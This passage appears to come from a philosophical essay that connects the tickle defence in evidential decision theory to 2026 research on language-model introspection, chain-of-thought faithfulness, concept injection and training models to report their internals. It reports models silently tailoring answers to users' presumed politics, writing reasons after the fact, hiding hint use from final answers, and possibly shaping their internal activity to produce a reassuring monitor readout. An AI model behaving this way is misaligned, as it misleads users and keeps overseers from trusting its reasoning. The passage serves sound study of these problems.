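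Two studies from March 2026 separate the reasoning from the answer that the user sees. *Lie to Me* (2026) searched the output of 12 models for words that acknowledged the hint and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the rates were 93% and 0%. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), the acknowledgement appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of cases. This gap matters a great deal to users but less to the tickle defence, because an EDT agent can condition on whatever enters its calculation, even if it doesn't report it.

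But a model can mention a hint without recognising its influence. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) therefore looked for a stricter sign, a statement in the reasoning that the model was going to tailor its answer. The study tested 15 open-weight models on 5,000 prompts containing clues to what the user believed. In one scenario, a county board is voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees, and the clue reveals the user's politics. The clue could be a plain summary or raw material such as the user's browsing history, and it could appear in the user's message or in a tool's output. The study counted a case only if the same model had taken no firm position without the clue.

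Answers followed the user's presumed preference 43% to 58% of the time, depending on how the clue arrived. In all 15 models, this tailoring was acknowledged in the reasoning less often when the clue was raw material than when it was a summary, and less often when it came from a tool than from the user. Unacknowledged tailoring was 3 to 21 percentage points more common in every model when the clue came from a tool. Misreading doesn't explain this well, because the 11 models that took a separate reading test identified which side a clue favoured more than 80% of the time.

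Gema and colleagues also told the models to name the source of every relevant piece of information and explain how it had shaped the answer. This narrowed the difference between tools and users in seven models and widened it in four. In four of those seven, it narrowed mainly because silent tailoring to the user's own message became more common. The exact rates are uncertain because a second AI judge found more acknowledgements than the first in every model, but it confirmed the main comparisons.

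These results resemble Sobel's popcorn case. Suppose the person who fills Newcomb's boxes also plants a clue that favours taking only one box if the million is there. Conditioning on the clue would protect the model, just as it did when the wording of the request depended on what was in the boxes. But a model that follows the clue without recognising its influence may attribute its inclination to its own deliberation. It would then be wrong about the inclination's source, even if it describes its beliefs and desires correctly.

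A model might still use information that its written reasoning leaves out. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, distinguish several ways the text can mislead. A model may settle on an answer first and then write reasons for it. It may need to write the steps to reach the answer, even though the words don't describe the computation. It may also encode information in its choice of words. The first is the most damaging here, because an agent that learned about itself by reading such reasons would condition on causes that played no part in its choice.

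Evidence on whether newer models reason more faithfully is mixed. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra suggests that its reasoning is less faithful than an earlier model's in some scenarios, and Astra can do many more tasks without writing out any reasoning. Anthropic's audits still find unfaithful reasoning, but less of it in more powerful models. No leading developer publishes tests covering all the ways that reasoning can mislead.

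### Noticing an injected thought

Eells's metatickle describes what the agent believes and wants when it chooses, so the most direct test would check whether a model can observe its current internal state. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness* (January 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested this by *concept injection*. To get a pattern that represents a word such as "dust", Lindsey recorded a model's internal activity just before it answered a request to talk about that word, then subtracted its average activity for other words. Lindsey then added this pattern to the model's activity in a new conversation, told the model that someone might have injected a thought, and asked whether it detected one.

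A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought and identified it correctly before writing the word for it. This order prevented the model from learning about the thought by reading its own output. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time when Lindsey injected the thought at the best strength and place in the network. When Lindsey injected nothing, the standard Claude models reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials.

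Suppose an agent could detect a desire to smoke this well, noticing it 20% of the time when it was there and never reporting it otherwise. An agent that noticed nothing would lower its chance of having the desire only from 50% to 44%, and the residual evidence would stay at about 0.56. Four in five agents with the desire would be in this position. An agent that did notice the desire would be protected, but only if false alarms were rare enough. In the smoking example they would have to occur less than about once in 265 trials, and a clean record in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to 3%. (A false alarm would also have to name this particular desire, which makes it less likely.)

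The experiment also made the task easier, because the model knew what to look for. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 responses suggested that it had recognised the injection. Lindsey speculates that a model may detect activity that doesn't fit its context. A preference the model has always had would not stand out like this. Lindsey leaves open whether the method could be extended to preferences and tendencies.

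In another experiment, Lindsey replaced a model's reply with a random word, such as "bread", and asked the model whether it had meant to say that. Models usually answered that it was an accident. When Lindsey injected the concept of bread before the reply, Opus 4.1 was more likely to accept the word as intended, and made up a reason for saying it. Injecting the concept after the reply did not have this effect.

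Opus 4.1 therefore seems to use its earlier state to judge what it intended, even without being asked to introspect. This is some evidence that an agent can notice its own inclinations. It also means that anyone who can alter the model's activity can give it a false intention, which the model will explain as its own.

Lindsey reserves "introspection" for access to current internal states and uses "self-modelling" for knowledge of the form "in situation X, I would do Y". Both can help an EDT agent, but in different problems. Introspection could reveal the craving in a smoking case, or the credences and desires in Eells's proposition R. If a developer knows a model's disposition from running it a thousand times, the model would need self-modelling to know the same thing. Detecting injected thoughts 20% of the time doesn't make a model better at predicting how often it takes one box.

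### Training a model to sense its own workings

In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Geiping (2026) instead trains models to report internal facts that someone else can check. Proprioception is the sense of where one's limbs are. Geiping's main example comes from mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small subnetworks called experts. At each layer, a router sends each piece of text to a few of them. Geiping asked models which expert a given layer had ranked highest for a given word. A model can't normally work this out from the text, and with 256 experts, a random guess would be right 1 time in 256. Anyone with access to the computation can look up the correct answer.

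The models learned to answer many questions of this kind, including how uncertain they had been about the next word, but not what share of the routing weight went to the leading expert. The training left their general abilities largely intact.

Training a model to report facts about itself changes those facts. Blandfort and Pawar met this problem when they trained models on records of the models' own behaviour, and Geiping faced it too. Geiping took the correct answer from the same computation that produced the model's response, instead of from a stored record. When the correct answer had changed during training, the models mostly gave the new one.

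The models failed in near-ties, where two experts score so nearly the same that a rounding difference decides between them. The rounding can change with how the computer groups its calculations. The models usually named one of the two experts but could only guess which had been selected. Similarly, an agent that is nearly indifferent between two acts could know how attractive each act was and still not know which one its next computation would produce. A predictor who could reproduce the rounding would know which act was coming when the agent did not.

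The study supports the premise that a system can have access to facts about its own internals, as long as its developers can supply the right answers in training. Developers can look up a router's choice because it is a number, but they can't look up a language model's desires, so Plunkett and colleagues had to estimate them from thousands of choices. Learning to report its routing also didn't make a model's reasoning noticeably more faithful or its answers more honest, so this skill may not extend to knowing the reasons for a choice.

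### Does it have to be introspection?

Researchers disagree about which of these abilities count as introspection. Comșa and Shanahan proposed a lightweight definition in 2025, under which a model introspects if it describes an internal state accurately and the state helps to cause the description. Lindsey adds that the state must not cause the description by way of the model's own output, and that the model must represent the state to itself before reporting it. Lindsey's experiments give only indirect evidence that models meet the last condition. Naphade and colleagues count any accurate, decision-relevant belief that a model has about its own policy, which includes much of what Lindsey calls self-modelling.

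Song and colleagues, who tested whether models could judge their own sampling temperature, require privileged access for introspection. If an outsider could learn as much by the same method, asking the model would be no better than asking an external evaluator. They also suggest that the definition could exclude very low-level states, such as the value of a single neuron. Some of Geiping's questions might then not count as introspection, which would be consistent with Geiping's distinction between proprioception and introspection.

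Developers who want to rely on a model's reports about itself can sensibly require the model to have privileged access. The tickle defence doesn't need privileged access, since a model can also learn about itself from records that anyone can read, and such access wouldn't always be enough for the defence. Song and colleagues compare the model with a third party who has no special knowledge of the situation and no more computing power than the model. Fallenstein's researcher has the agent's source code and could run it as many times as necessary, so a model could pass Song and colleagues' test and still know less about itself than this researcher does.

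### Reading the tickle from outside

If the source of the knowledge doesn't matter, a tool could supply the tickle. Huttegger's agent learned about the million from a tickle in its little finger, but a light on a dashboard would have worked equally well. Suppose a developer used a tool to translate a model's internal activity into text, and showed the model the result before it chose. An EDT agent that read "this system has the desire" could condition on that report as it would on a craving.

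Existing tools don't work this way. Geiping observes that outside decoders are separate from the main model, which has no access to their output. A developer could easily paste the output into the prompt, but it is harder to know whether the output is accurate. Geiping points out that linear probes, simple tools that researchers fit to a model's internal activity to read off some property, are themselves interpretations based on data. Anyone with access to the computation can check a report about a router, but there is no objective signal for checking a probe that measures how good or bad an act seems to a model. Lindsey likewise concedes that the patterns used in concept injection may have meanings for the model beyond the word they were meant to represent.

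Incomplete self-knowledge may be a bigger obstacle to the tickle defence than inaccurate self-knowledge. A tool that reads one desire correctly can settle a smoking case in which that desire is the only link between the act and the hidden state. In most other cases, the agent must also know that nothing else connects the two, and a tool that finds some influences can't show that it has found them all.

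The tool could be incomplete or even inaccurate and still work if the predictor relied on it too. If someone fills Newcomb's boxes according to the tool's report on a model, showing the model that report blocks the path between its choice and the boxes, even if the tool has misread the model's desires. The case of the doctor who prescribed from an incomplete record was similar, because researchers needed only that record. Developers could therefore protect a model from a predictor by showing the model the predictor's evidence, provided they knew what it was.

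A model might also learn to influence the readout. In another of Lindsey's experiments, models were told to think about a certain word, such as "aquariums", while writing out an unrelated sentence. Their internal activity represented the word more strongly than when they were told *not* to think about it, and a promise of reward had much the same effect as an instruction. An EDT agent that expected to see a readout of its desires would have a reason to manage the news about them by thinking in whatever way produced a reassuring readout, unless it discounted the result because it knew what it had done. Developers could take the readout before the model learned what choice it faced, but the desire might not yet have shown up in its activity.
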